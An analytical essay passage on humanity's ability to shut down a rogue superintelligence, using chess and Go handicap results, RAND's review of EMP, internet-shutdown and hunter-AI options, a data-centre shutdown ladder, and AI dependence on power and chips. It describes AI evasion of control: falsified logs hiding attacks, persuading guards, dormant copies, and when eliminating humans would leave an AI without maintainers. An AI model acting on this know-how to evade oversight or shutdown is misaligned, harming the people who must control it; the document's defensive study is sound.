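| Two knights | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | about 2000 |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
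| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | about 2600 |

The figure for two knights relies on only five games and some guesswork. The two rows for a missing rook are more reliable, and they differ by about 500 rating points. Leela's developers count each point of material as roughly 70 rating points when they compare handicaps, so the extra time is worth about 7 points of material, more than a rook and less than a queen.

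People who first think about a shutdown when the emergency starts are like blitz players. They have little time to think, however many power stations they control. If they work out a plan and rehearse it beforehand, they can do much of that thinking while they still have time.

### A million games, and who chose to play them

By December 2025 the odds versions of Leela had played more than a million games online. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) graphs the results of many games in which Leela started with two or more pieces missing, sorted by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. In Gillen's own experience, Leela overcomes the handicap more often than not. He compares playing it to playing chess while tired, because he keeps making mistakes that seem avoidable afterwards.

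Gillen thinks his figures make the program look stronger than it is. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing often stay to try again. Leela also answers quickly, which tempts people to hurry. A commenter adds that the games don't affect anybody's rating, so players may resign early and ask for another. Some groups contain very few games, and one spike comes from a single person who played over a thousand. The graphs are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size. The Jerusalem tournament, where players had money at stake, is the better measurement.

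In other ways, Leela's results understate how far skill can make up for a handicap. Leela trained against an average of many human players, and Gillen suggests that it could study a particular person's past games to predict their mistakes. It could also search longer. Another commenter thinks the odds versions gained hundreds of rating points in about a year, so a handicap that is large enough against this year's version may be too small against next year's.

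### The limit that remains

Leela, like any player, can't win or even draw from a hopeless position unless its opponent makes a mistake. For example, anyone who has learned the method can force checkmate within ten moves with a king and queen against a lone king. Titotal was right that skill can't make up for every handicap, but the Leela results show that it can make up for much larger ones than his games suggested.

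Even a beginner can beat the chess engine Leela if its handicap is large enough. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, played Leela without its bishops and knights. It took him nine games, including one stalemate, to win. Once he had exchanged most of the remaining pieces, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger, and its greater skill hardly mattered. A countermeasure has the same advantage if it leaves an AI system with few options and people can inspect all of them.

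The other limit is perfect play. A perfect player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, so nobody can do better against a perfect opponent. Chess is unsolved, but with perfect play it is probably a draw. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) notes that the vast majority of games between top programs are draws, as are most correspondence games in which players may use computers. In one match between Leela and Stockfish, 99 of 100 games were draws, according to the thread *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match*.

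A rough calculation puts an upper bound on a perfect player's rating. Suppose that every position offers three sensible moves, at least one of which keeps the draw. A player who picks among them at random has at least a (1/3)⁴⁰ chance of drawing a 40-move game against a perfect opponent. A draw is worth half a point, so the player's expected score is at least 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 7,750 points. Magnus Carlsen, whose record rating is 2882, is surely better than this random player, so a perfect player would rate no higher than about 10,600. With games of 64 moves, which is closer to the average for computers, the bound rises to about 15,200.

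Other estimates are lower. Ferreira found in 2013 that a chess program gained about 66 rating points for each extra half-move it looked ahead. If that rate continued to the end of a typical game, perfect play would be rated about 6,900, though the gains probably shrink. Draws also become more common as players improve, and extending that trend in a straight line gives a draw rate of 100% at a rating of about 5,200. All these estimates are well above the ratings of today's programs, which are around 3,600.

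That room may matter less than it seems, because a rating depends on the opponents. A perfect player that chose at random among drawing moves would never lose a level game, but it might repeatedly draw with a fairly ordinary program because it wouldn't try to make the game difficult for its opponent. Stockfish beats Leela in level games, yet Leela does far better than Stockfish against people when playing without a queen. So we can't infer from the rating of perfect play how large a handicap the best possible exploiter of human mistakes could overcome, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

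Today's chess programs are not perfect. The Spectator shows a 2025 game in which Stockfish rated its position as practically winning, although human players could easily see that it had no way through Leela's defences.

### A blind spot in Go

In Go, a much weaker player has beaten a superhuman program without being given a head start. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human.

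Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses, and it could query the copy to predict KataGo's replies. An early version won through a technicality in the scoring, which left many Go players unimpressed. A later version won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength without the technicality, even though human amateurs could beat that version.

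The later program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the program's own, then slowly encloses the ring from outside. A competent amateur would see the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

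Repairs have not worked well against new attackers. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three of them. KataGo's developers had added positions with such rings to its training. The researchers tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and then a different type of neural network. The repairs gave some protection against attacks already known, but new attackers trained against the repaired programs won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variants of the ring. On the published evidence as of 2026, no Go program seems to have withstood a newly trained attacker of this kind since.

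KataGo misses a flaw that an amateur can understand in a few minutes, which shows that a player can be far better than people on average without being better in every position. This is evidence against the critics' view that a superior planner is unlikely to have missed a flaw that an outsider can see.

However, this flaw was found by a computer search with unlimited practice against a fixed copy of KataGo, not by people studying the board. Developers could run a similar search on an AI model before releasing it, because they have its files and can run as many tests as they can afford. But a superintelligence might recognise the tests, and unlike KataGo it would probably not lose to the same trick 14 times. People might get only one chance to use such a flaw. That could be enough if the countermeasure is decisive, but it would be unwise to rely on it without having already found the flaw.

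### From the board to the world

Chess leaves out much that would help the cleverer side in a real conflict. Titotal lists secret information, new technology, betrayal and a far greater choice of strategies. Chess players also know that they are in a game. If a superintelligence hid until it was sure of winning, as several commenters on his essay expect, people's extra resources would go unused for most of the conflict. And a player who starts without a queen can get one only by moving a pawn all the way across the board, whereas a rogue AI might make up for its disadvantage by stealing computing power or persuading people to work for it.

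Another commenter points to strategy games in which human players regularly beat the computer even though it gets large extra resources at higher difficulty levels. This is fair evidence that good planning can overcome a material disadvantage. But the computer players in such games are often very poor planners, so they resemble Kaufman's eight-year-old more than a government with time to prepare.

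In the real world, people also have options that chess players lack, such as changing the rules or refusing to play. Kaufman changed the rules by allowing each player another second per move, and only then did anyone win his prize. New rules did not stop Eurisko from winning its war game a second time, but the organisers then said they would hold no more tournaments if it won again, and Lenat stopped entering it. Refusing to play against a superintelligence would mean not building it or not running it, and everybody able to build one would have to refuse.

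Defenders who only want to prevent a takeover may not need to win, either, since a draw might be enough. Players in the 2026 challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually repeat moves when it was far behind, though a draw did little to help them win the prize. A draw ends a chess game, but people who had held off a rogue AI would have to do so again the next day, perhaps against a better version.

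The ban on computer help may be the most important rule. Kaufman withheld the prize from anybody he suspected of using a chess program, because even a weak player with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would be expected to win. Nobody would enforce such a ban in a real conflict. Titotal suggests that people with far greater resources and a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a more intelligent one they can't. That is almost certainly true in chess, but a chess player can be sure that Stockfish isn't deliberately giving bad advice, and people relying on an AI in a real conflict might not have that assurance.

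## Large-scale countermeasures: electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown and defensive AI

Unlike chess players, governments control nuclear weapons and can give orders to companies that run large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what it would take to use three extreme measures against a rogue AI: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools that would attack the rogue system. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, Vermeer complains that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

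Vermeer considers only the worst kind of incident, in which the rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and the authorities have already concluded that it is an imminent and catastrophic danger. The first three of the defender's six steps are therefore complete, since people have noticed the problem, identified its cause and agreed to act. He also considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He supposes that an AI this dangerous might be able to "survive and function without human maintainers".

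### Electromagnetic pulse

When a nuclear weapon explodes in space, its radiation knocks electrons loose in the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which produces a brief and very strong electromagnetic pulse. In 1962, the pulse from a US test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some 300 street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away.

The pulse creates a voltage in any wire it meets, and longer wires pick up more. The usual benchmark for its peak strength is 50,000 volts per metre, so one centimetre of wire would pick up about 500 volts, which can destroy a small electronic component.

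Computers indoors would be exposed to a much weaker field. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same centimetre of wire. Concrete and masonry protect less, but still significantly, and many devices have some built-in protection against static electricity. The large data centres that would be the main targets may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

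Each detonation also covers a limited area. It can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. A more powerful bomb hardly helps, because the field stops growing at about the benchmark level. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 detonations would cover the contiguous United States at that strength. Covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150, and by the same arithmetic all of it would take 1,500. The atmosphere also needs an unknown amount of time to recover between detonations, so the first would warn a rogue AI while its machines elsewhere were still running.

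The plan would work only if four assumptions all held:

1. The pulse does enough damage to the electronics the AI uses.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
3. The pulse harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

The third is doubtful because people need electricity for water, hospitals and communications, and the AI might restore itself from backups on shielded machines. As for the fourth, a series of American warheads exploding above other countries would look like the start of a nuclear war. Advance warnings might help if other governments believed them.

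Vermeer thinks all four assumptions may be extremely unlikely to hold together, especially if the effect had to be global. Hitting a short list of known data centres would take fewer weapons, but anyone with that list could cut the power to those buildings instead, with far less damage and little risk of nuclear war.

The electrical grid is probably easier to damage than a shielded data centre, because its long lines pick up so much energy. A pulse could therefore cut off an AI's power even if its computers survived. Vermeer mentions this, but he treats damage to the grid mainly as a drawback and leaves its use against an AI to later work.

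### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and its existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which people could combine.

The first would interfere with routing. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws those announcements, traffic can no longer reach those addresses through it. On 4 October 2021, a mistake during maintenance led Facebook's network to withdraw some of its announcements, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

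To do this to the whole internet, the US government would need to control nearly all the largest backbone companies at once. Most of these are probably outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. Other networks would detect the change, and some of their systems might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also build new routes through smaller networks and machines it already controlled.

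The domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use, looks like an easier target because only 12 operators run its 13 root servers. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But the operators would have to switch off nearly 2,000 machines around the world that share the work, and most lookups would fail only after about a day because many other servers keep copies of the directory.

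The bigger difficulty is that a program doesn't need domain names if it has the numerical addresses. Vermeer calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem". The Conficker worm is good evidence for his point, since its human programmers moved it off domain names within months.

The third way is to physically disconnect the equipment. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 internet exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables, including some still planned, carry over 99% of the traffic between continents. A small number of exchanges handle much of the total, so people could disrupt most traffic without reaching every site. But satellites, private cables and connections within each country would still work. The effort would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Vermeer judges that a complete physical disconnection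 would be impossible in any useful time.

Even a partial internet shutdown might greatly hinder an AI that was still spreading, because copies of it would have to travel over slow, patched-together links. If the model takes up 500 gigabytes, sending a copy takes a little over an hour at one gigabit per second, but 46 days at one megabit per second. A page of instructions would get through either connection in a fraction of a second, so slow links would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating.

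No version of the shutdown would delete the copies of the AI. A copy in a data centre that still had power would keep running, and one stored on a disk could be started later. People would have to find the copies without the internet while dealing with the loss of payments, traffic control, emergency services and much of industry. If they gave up and reconnected the networks too early, the surviving copies could start to spread again.

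In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026), who reviewed Vermeer's paper, separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. The central rule of his plan for responding to loss-of-control incidents is that people must finish neutralisation before they relax containment. He expects neutralisation to be much harder if the AI resists, since it might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade people to spare it.

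### AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release AI tools that would pursue the rogue AI from machine to machine. He describes two kinds.

One kind of defensive AI would take away the computing power the rogue AI needs. Edward Geist calls such programs "digital vermin" because they would act like an invasive pest that eats another species' food. They would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing power on useless calculations. To do this, they would have to break into computers, adapt to new ones and survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

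The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Unlike digital vermin, it would aim to eradicate the rogue AI, so it would have to be thorough. Vermin would halve the rogue AI's computing power by occupying half its machines, but deleting half its copies might achieve very little if the remaining ones could replace them within days.

In August 2003 somebody released a crude version of the hunter, a worm named Welchia that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as an earlier worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw and was programmed to remove itself later. Its search for more machines overloaded many networks, and the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for several hours. Welchia did this damage while working more or less as intended, and Blaster had no means of resisting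 it.

A hunter would need considerable skill and independence to defeat a rogue AI, and people would have to keep control of it throughout. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it too weak. But people could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered, defended machines. The hunter would be like a chess player who starts with extra pieces, and the results with Leela suggest that such an advantage could make up for a considerable difference in skill, though it is unknown how large the advantage would have to be.

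Some people think only a second superintelligence could stop the first from gaining a decisive advantage, a hypothesis that the essay *option control* examines. If they are right, a defensive AI strong enough to win would raise the same question as the AI it was built to stop, which is how anyone could switch it off.

Vermeer rates the AI tools as more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. Nobody has built either kind of tool for this purpose.

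### Using the measures together

Vermeer suggests using the three measures in layers. People would first release the AI tools, then shut down the internet to limit whatever was left, and keep the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort.

The order matters because the measures can interfere with one another. The defensive AI travels over the internet and depends on data centres, so an internet shutdown would stop it from moving between computers, and an electromagnetic pulse might destroy the computers it runs on.

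The measures would also tend to fail together. If each had a 20% chance of success and their outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed about 49% of the time. But an AI with shielded spare machines, its own power supply and a way to communicate without the public internet would be well placed to withstand all three. Vermeer accepts that the combination might not be enough.

He draws three conclusions:

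- The existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide.
- Planning and coordination before a crisis could make better options available.
- Without a reliable cure, it is imperative to prevent such a crisis.

The first follows from his analysis, though the paper is only a preliminary look at three options. The second is plausible, but he did not test it. He recommended coordination because the options he examined were weak, but he had excluded any that required lengthy coordination. Fifty governments acting together might do much better than one, but disagreements might also delay them during the crucial week. He lists several proposals for prevention but does not compare them.

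### Cutting power to one data centre

The simplest proposal is to cut the power to the building where the AI runs. Vermeer mentions this as a possible alternative to a pulse but does not assess it. He leaves out local measures because they do not reach the whole world, although he says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His verdict on the three global options therefore doesn't show that cutting the building's power would fail.

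*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines this local measure in the United States and places it last in a series of escalating responses, because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer or company using it | It hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely |
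| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Order others to disconnect it | Network companies, exchanges, owner of the building | One missed connection is enough |
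| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In one example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for commercial hacking and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the adapted model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and demands payments that it describes as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

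Colgan and colleagues find that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an AI agent quickly, even if they knew which building it was running in and it was only moderately capable. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order. Once the grid power was cut, on-site backup power would keep the computers running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. People would also have to stop the generators or wait for them to run out of fuel. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals deal mostly with who should decide to stop a system and too little with how to stop it.

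These obstacles are much easier to overcome than those facing a global shutdown. A legislature could settle who may order a power cut, and inspectors could find out in advance how to stop a building's generators. The report is also about a peacetime legal order. In an obvious emergency, officials would probably act first and argue about the law afterwards.

The analysis is explicitly limited to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a model could run in many smaller, less visible places. Some of these would be abroad. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes that point in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help If AI Goes Rogue*, but adds that emergency shutdowns can still help against some problems. Switching off the original system also cannot undo what others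 have already done with its output, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

Local measures therefore work best before an AI has spread, so early detection is crucial. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitors ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20. Monitors like these would miss many attacks, though they might catch an agent that had to try several different attacks.

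Vermeer's scenario begins after all this has failed. He is pessimistic about what could be done at that point, but someone who agrees with him could still be optimistic about stopping the same AI a month earlier, when it was in one building.

### An AI that needs no maintenance

Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers, and this assumption largely determines the conclusion. People who defend the off switch usually assume that an AI would need human workers to keep its electricity and machines running. Vermeer's AI doesn't need them, so a measure can defeat it only by destroying its hardware or finding its copies.

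An internet shutdown would be more effective without this assumption. Vermeer says that a shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it. But if the AI still needed people to replace broken parts, they could isolate its copies and refuse to repair them, which would eradicate it if the containment lasted long enough. Damage to the grid would also be more serious for an AI that could not repair power lines itself.

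The measures would still harm people, who also need the grid and the networks and might not be able to hold out until the AI's machines failed. But the outcome would then depend on which side could hold out longer, and the paper doesn't examine that.

Vermeer made this choice because he wants to know what could be done about an AI that threatens humanity as a whole, and he argues that such an AI might need this kind of independence. A takeover does not require it, however, and countermeasures that fail against Vermeer's AI might work against one that still needed human crews.

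### Hardening infrastructure beforehand

People could also change the infrastructure before a crisis, so that an AI would have fewer ways to use it and a shutdown would do less harm. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience and recommends two kinds. The first would make it harder for an AI to take control, for example through robots whose hardware requires an authorisation code, or power stations with a physical emergency stop under human control. The second would prepare people to live through a shutdown, with reserves of food and medicine and spare capacity in the power system.

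The second kind might matter more than it seems. Officials who expect an internet shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order one, and a rogue AI could count on that. If officials know the country can manage for a month without the internet, they are more likely to act in time. An AI that could foresee this would also have less reason to attempt a takeover.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on limits that apply to any intelligence, such as the laws of physics and the mathematics of information. In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Alice and Bob add defences as AIvan's assumed abilities grow. They keep their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals, and finally use a one-time pad.

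A one-time pad is a list of random numbers, at least as long as the message, that only Alice and Bob have. Alice shifts each letter along the alphabet by the next number on the list, and Bob shifts it back. If AIvan intercepts the letters QXJ, the message could be YES or NAY, because each would produce QXJ with exactly one list, and all lists are equally likely. Greater intelligence doesn't help AIvan, because the letters contain no information about which message is right. The method only works if Alice and Bob exchange the list secretly beforehand and never use it twice.

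AIvan might do better to steal the list or talk Bob into handing it over. Yudkowsky once tested a similar danger by playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who had agreed to keep him in. Some let him out and others refused. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that persuasion can get around a technical barrier, but argue that it is uncertain and risks exposing the attacker. They recommend requiring several people to approve anything important.

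Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one guard. If three guards must all agree before it gets access, and they decide independently, its chance of getting access falls to 0.3³, or under 3%. That chance may be much higher if the guards share a manager who can be fooled, or if an argument that convinces one tends to convince them all. Each guard who refuses may also raise the alarm.

The same rule would be a mistake for an off switch. If three people must all agree to *stop* the system, the AI only has to win over one of them, and its chance of preventing a shutdown rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Access should therefore require everyone's consent, but any one person should be able to order a shutdown. That would produce more false alarms, which are expensive when the switch controls a power station, and would give saboteurs a new target.

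The case against relying on such hardening is strong, because human attackers have already beaten many of the same defences. Iran kept the control systems of its Natanz enrichment plant off the internet, yet the Stuxnet worm reached them and damaged the centrifuges. A defence based on physics can still fail if people install it badly or if it leaves parts of the system uncovered. Somebody would also have to protect each of the many things an attacker could turn against people, including vehicles, water systems and chemical plants. Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim for barriers that slow the AI down and make it more likely to be noticed, rather than for perfect security, and they call the feasibility of this a hypothesis.

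Another approach is to make shutdown the default. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. If the licences expired regularly, people could stop a rogue AI by not renewing them, without having to find every copy. This would solve one of the hardest of the defender's six steps, at least for copies on such chips. But developers would first have to secure the mechanism against tampering, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require it. An AI could still use older chips that lack the mechanism, if it could get enough of them.

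More ordinary rules could make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computers, move money or hire people. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud-computing companies, online financial services and freelance work sites.

All these measures take time. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across its research, that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Replacing most of the world's AI chips or securing its power stations would take years, so hardening can do little against a superintelligence that appears suddenly or soon. But many of the same measures would also protect against criminals, hostile governments and people who deliberately misuse AI, which gives governments a reason to pay for them even if they doubt that a rogue superintelligence will ever exist.

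## What an AI system needs from human-run infrastructure

Unlike Vermeer's rogue AI, today's AI systems cannot survive without human maintainers. A running model needs constant electricity and cooling. Its hardware needs spare parts within weeks and new chips within years, and making those chips takes factories, specialised machines, mines and people who know how to run them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that physical equipment matters more for AI than for most earlier digital technologies, because the most capable systems run on expensive chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. The paper adds that this dependence would shrink if capable AI came to need less computing.

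If people stopped maintaining this infrastructure, some of it would fail within hours and some might last for decades. The evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Engineers have measured how often chips fail, but nobody has tested how long a national power grid would run unattended.

### Power stations with nobody in them

The most detailed estimates come from *when the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, Una's answer in the early 2000s to a reader of the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. The question was a joke, but Una had spent many months in power-station control rooms and also asked nuclear operators and gas-pipeline experts.

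| Power station | If everybody leaves at once | If staff have warning and some stay |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days on stored coal, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days, while the pipelines keep their pressure | Uncertain, because most stations store little or no gas |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until it needs refuelling |
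| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

Coal power stations stop first because somebody has to push the coal onto a conveyor with a bulldozer. Their control room operators also have to respond to an alarm every one to three hours on average.

The grid would probably fail before the most durable stations did, because supply has to match demand at every moment. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas froze power stations just as people turned up their heating. The frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4 before operators could disconnect enough customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). In August 2003 a series of faults and human errors blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the causes included power lines that overheated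 and sagged into trees, and poorly maintained control-room alarms. More than 265 power stations shut down within a few hours, although operators were trying to stop the collapse. They did isolate a working section in western New York, which they later used to restart the rest.

With no operators at all, Una expects scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also gives fossil-fuel stations 24 hours or less. These are informed but old guesses. Coal produced about half of US electricity when Una wrote and now produces less than a fifth. But the blackouts of 2003 and 2021 are well documented and show how quickly a grid can fail even with people working to save it.

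However, a superintelligence with access to the control systems could run the control room without staff. It could answer the alarms, balance the load and cut off whole cities to protect the stations it needed. Una's figures for a station with some staff are therefore a better guide to what it could achieve, although staff can also do physical work that software can't, such as driving an ordinary bulldozer or replacing a cracked pump.

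When COVID-19 arrived, utilities had to consider how few people they could manage with. They feared that power stations and lines could become damaged or inoperable if too many essential workers fell ill, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic*. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020) reports that a power station in Utah stored food on site and expected to run with a skeleton crew for an extended period, while other companies isolated their operators or postponed non-critical maintenance. All these plans kept some people at work, and postponed maintenance has to be done eventually.

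Power stations also need fuel and parts from elsewhere. A 2008 University of Minnesota report, described in CIDRAP News' *Report says pandemic will threaten coal, power supplies*, warned that a pandemic could interrupt coal deliveries and endanger the power system in most of the United States. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) found few cases in which people had kept a power source going without modern supply chains, and found that most power stations need regular replacements for key equipment. The author calls this part of the research very shallow, so the claim that a station would fail within months or a few years without new parts is plausible but poorly tested.

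A data centre can run on its own generators for a while. National Geographic reports that emergency diesel generators fail 40% of the time, and that most would last no more than a day or two without someone to refuel them and check the oil. It was describing generators at places such as hospitals, and data-centre owners may maintain theirs better. The article also says that a small local grid with solar panels, batteries and automatic controls could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. The article was promoting such grids, but the equipment does exist.

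Cooling can fail even while the power is on. Nvidia's current racks, cabinets that each hold 72 of its AI chips, draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nearly all that power becomes heat. If the equipment that removes the heat stopped, 100 litres of water circulating through a 130-kilowatt rack would warm by 30°C in about a minute and a half. The chips would then shut down automatically to prevent damage. A cooling failure can therefore stop a model within minutes without destroying anything.

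### How long the chips last

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). According to an essay by AI Impacts, these last about 5–7 years, after which somebody has to replace them. Newer evidence on their lifetime is mixed.

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an anonymous Google engineer's claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), David Bader, a professor of data science, puts the GPU failure rate at about 9% a year. At that rate, half would still work after a little over seven years, and 39% after ten.

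Other evidence suggests that AI chips last longer. BGR also reports that Google still runs its own AI chips at full load after seven or eight years. Goedecke, a blogger who reviewed the evidence in 2026, cites the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020. He also found an anonymous comment about a university cluster that had lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That would be less than 4% a year, and at that rate half of them would still work after 18 years. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed a working life of eight years or more, according to the Russian-language article *Nvidia* (2026).

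Several of these sources have an interest in how long chips are thought to last. Nvidia wants its customers to believe that its chips last, and cloud companies report higher profits if they spread the cost of a chip over more years. The investor Michael Burry has accused the largest of them of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. CoreWeave's contract shows that customers still want old GPUs, but not that any particular GPU will survive until 2029. Tom's Hardware explains that many older buildings can't power or cool the new racks, so their owners have no better use for the space.

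The AI Impacts figure is a reasonable estimate of how long an owner would keep a GPU, but it is probably too low for how long a GPU can work. Owners replace chips partly because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. An AI system that couldn't get new chips would keep the old ones, and could run them more slowly and at lower temperatures. It would then have a gradually shrinking stock of working chips for ten years or more, if something kept the rest of the equipment running.

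Faults in that equipment are more frequent. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If nobody repaired anything, a failure rate of 2% a month would halve the number of working machines in just under three years, and a rate of 5% would halve it in just over one. Robots or people could delay this by taking parts from broken machines. Owners now deal with failures partly by keeping spare capacity. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analysed two and a half years of errors on a research supercomputer, projects that larger systems would need 5–20% more machines than the work requires.

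### Where new chips come from

The newest data centres use about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large power station, and BGR says they contain hundreds of thousands of GPUs. At Bader's failure rate, technicians in a building with 500,000 GPUs would have to replace more than 120 a day.

Demand for such buildings already exceeds supply. By August 2026 CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts in operation. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that the supply of chips is also concentrated. The Dutch company ASML holds a unique position in making the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC is central to manufacturing and packaging the most advanced chips. A few Korean and American firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, a small number of companies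 operate the worldwide cloud platforms, and none of the suppliers in this chain can take over another's job.

This concentration would not make an AI system fail quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the power of a bottleneck depends on how much stock customers hold and how long it takes to approve another supplier or build new capacity. If TSMC's factories closed tomorrow, every model now in use would keep running, but AI companies would find it much harder to expand, and over the following years they would run short of replacement chips.

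Chip production also depends on mines further up the supply chain. Chipmakers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from around one town, Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there for about two weeks in 2024, but chip factories kept running because the industry had quartz in stock.

A power failure would stop an AI system within hours or days, while the loss of chip factories or mines might not affect it for years. An AI system that killed the people who run this infrastructure would lose all of it at once.

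### Why killing everybody might be suicide

In 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that losing a conflict with a very capable AI might look like everybody on Earth suddenly falling dead. AI Impacts responded in its essay that both sides can lose a conflict. It argued that if everybody died in a world like today's, the power stations would stop, nobody would make replacement parts, and the AI would soon stop too.

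The essay considers several objections. The AI might be able to do everything by itself, but it could not be sure without trying, so it would be staking its future on untested skills. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory or maintaining a power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade. The AI might force or persuade skilled people to help, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

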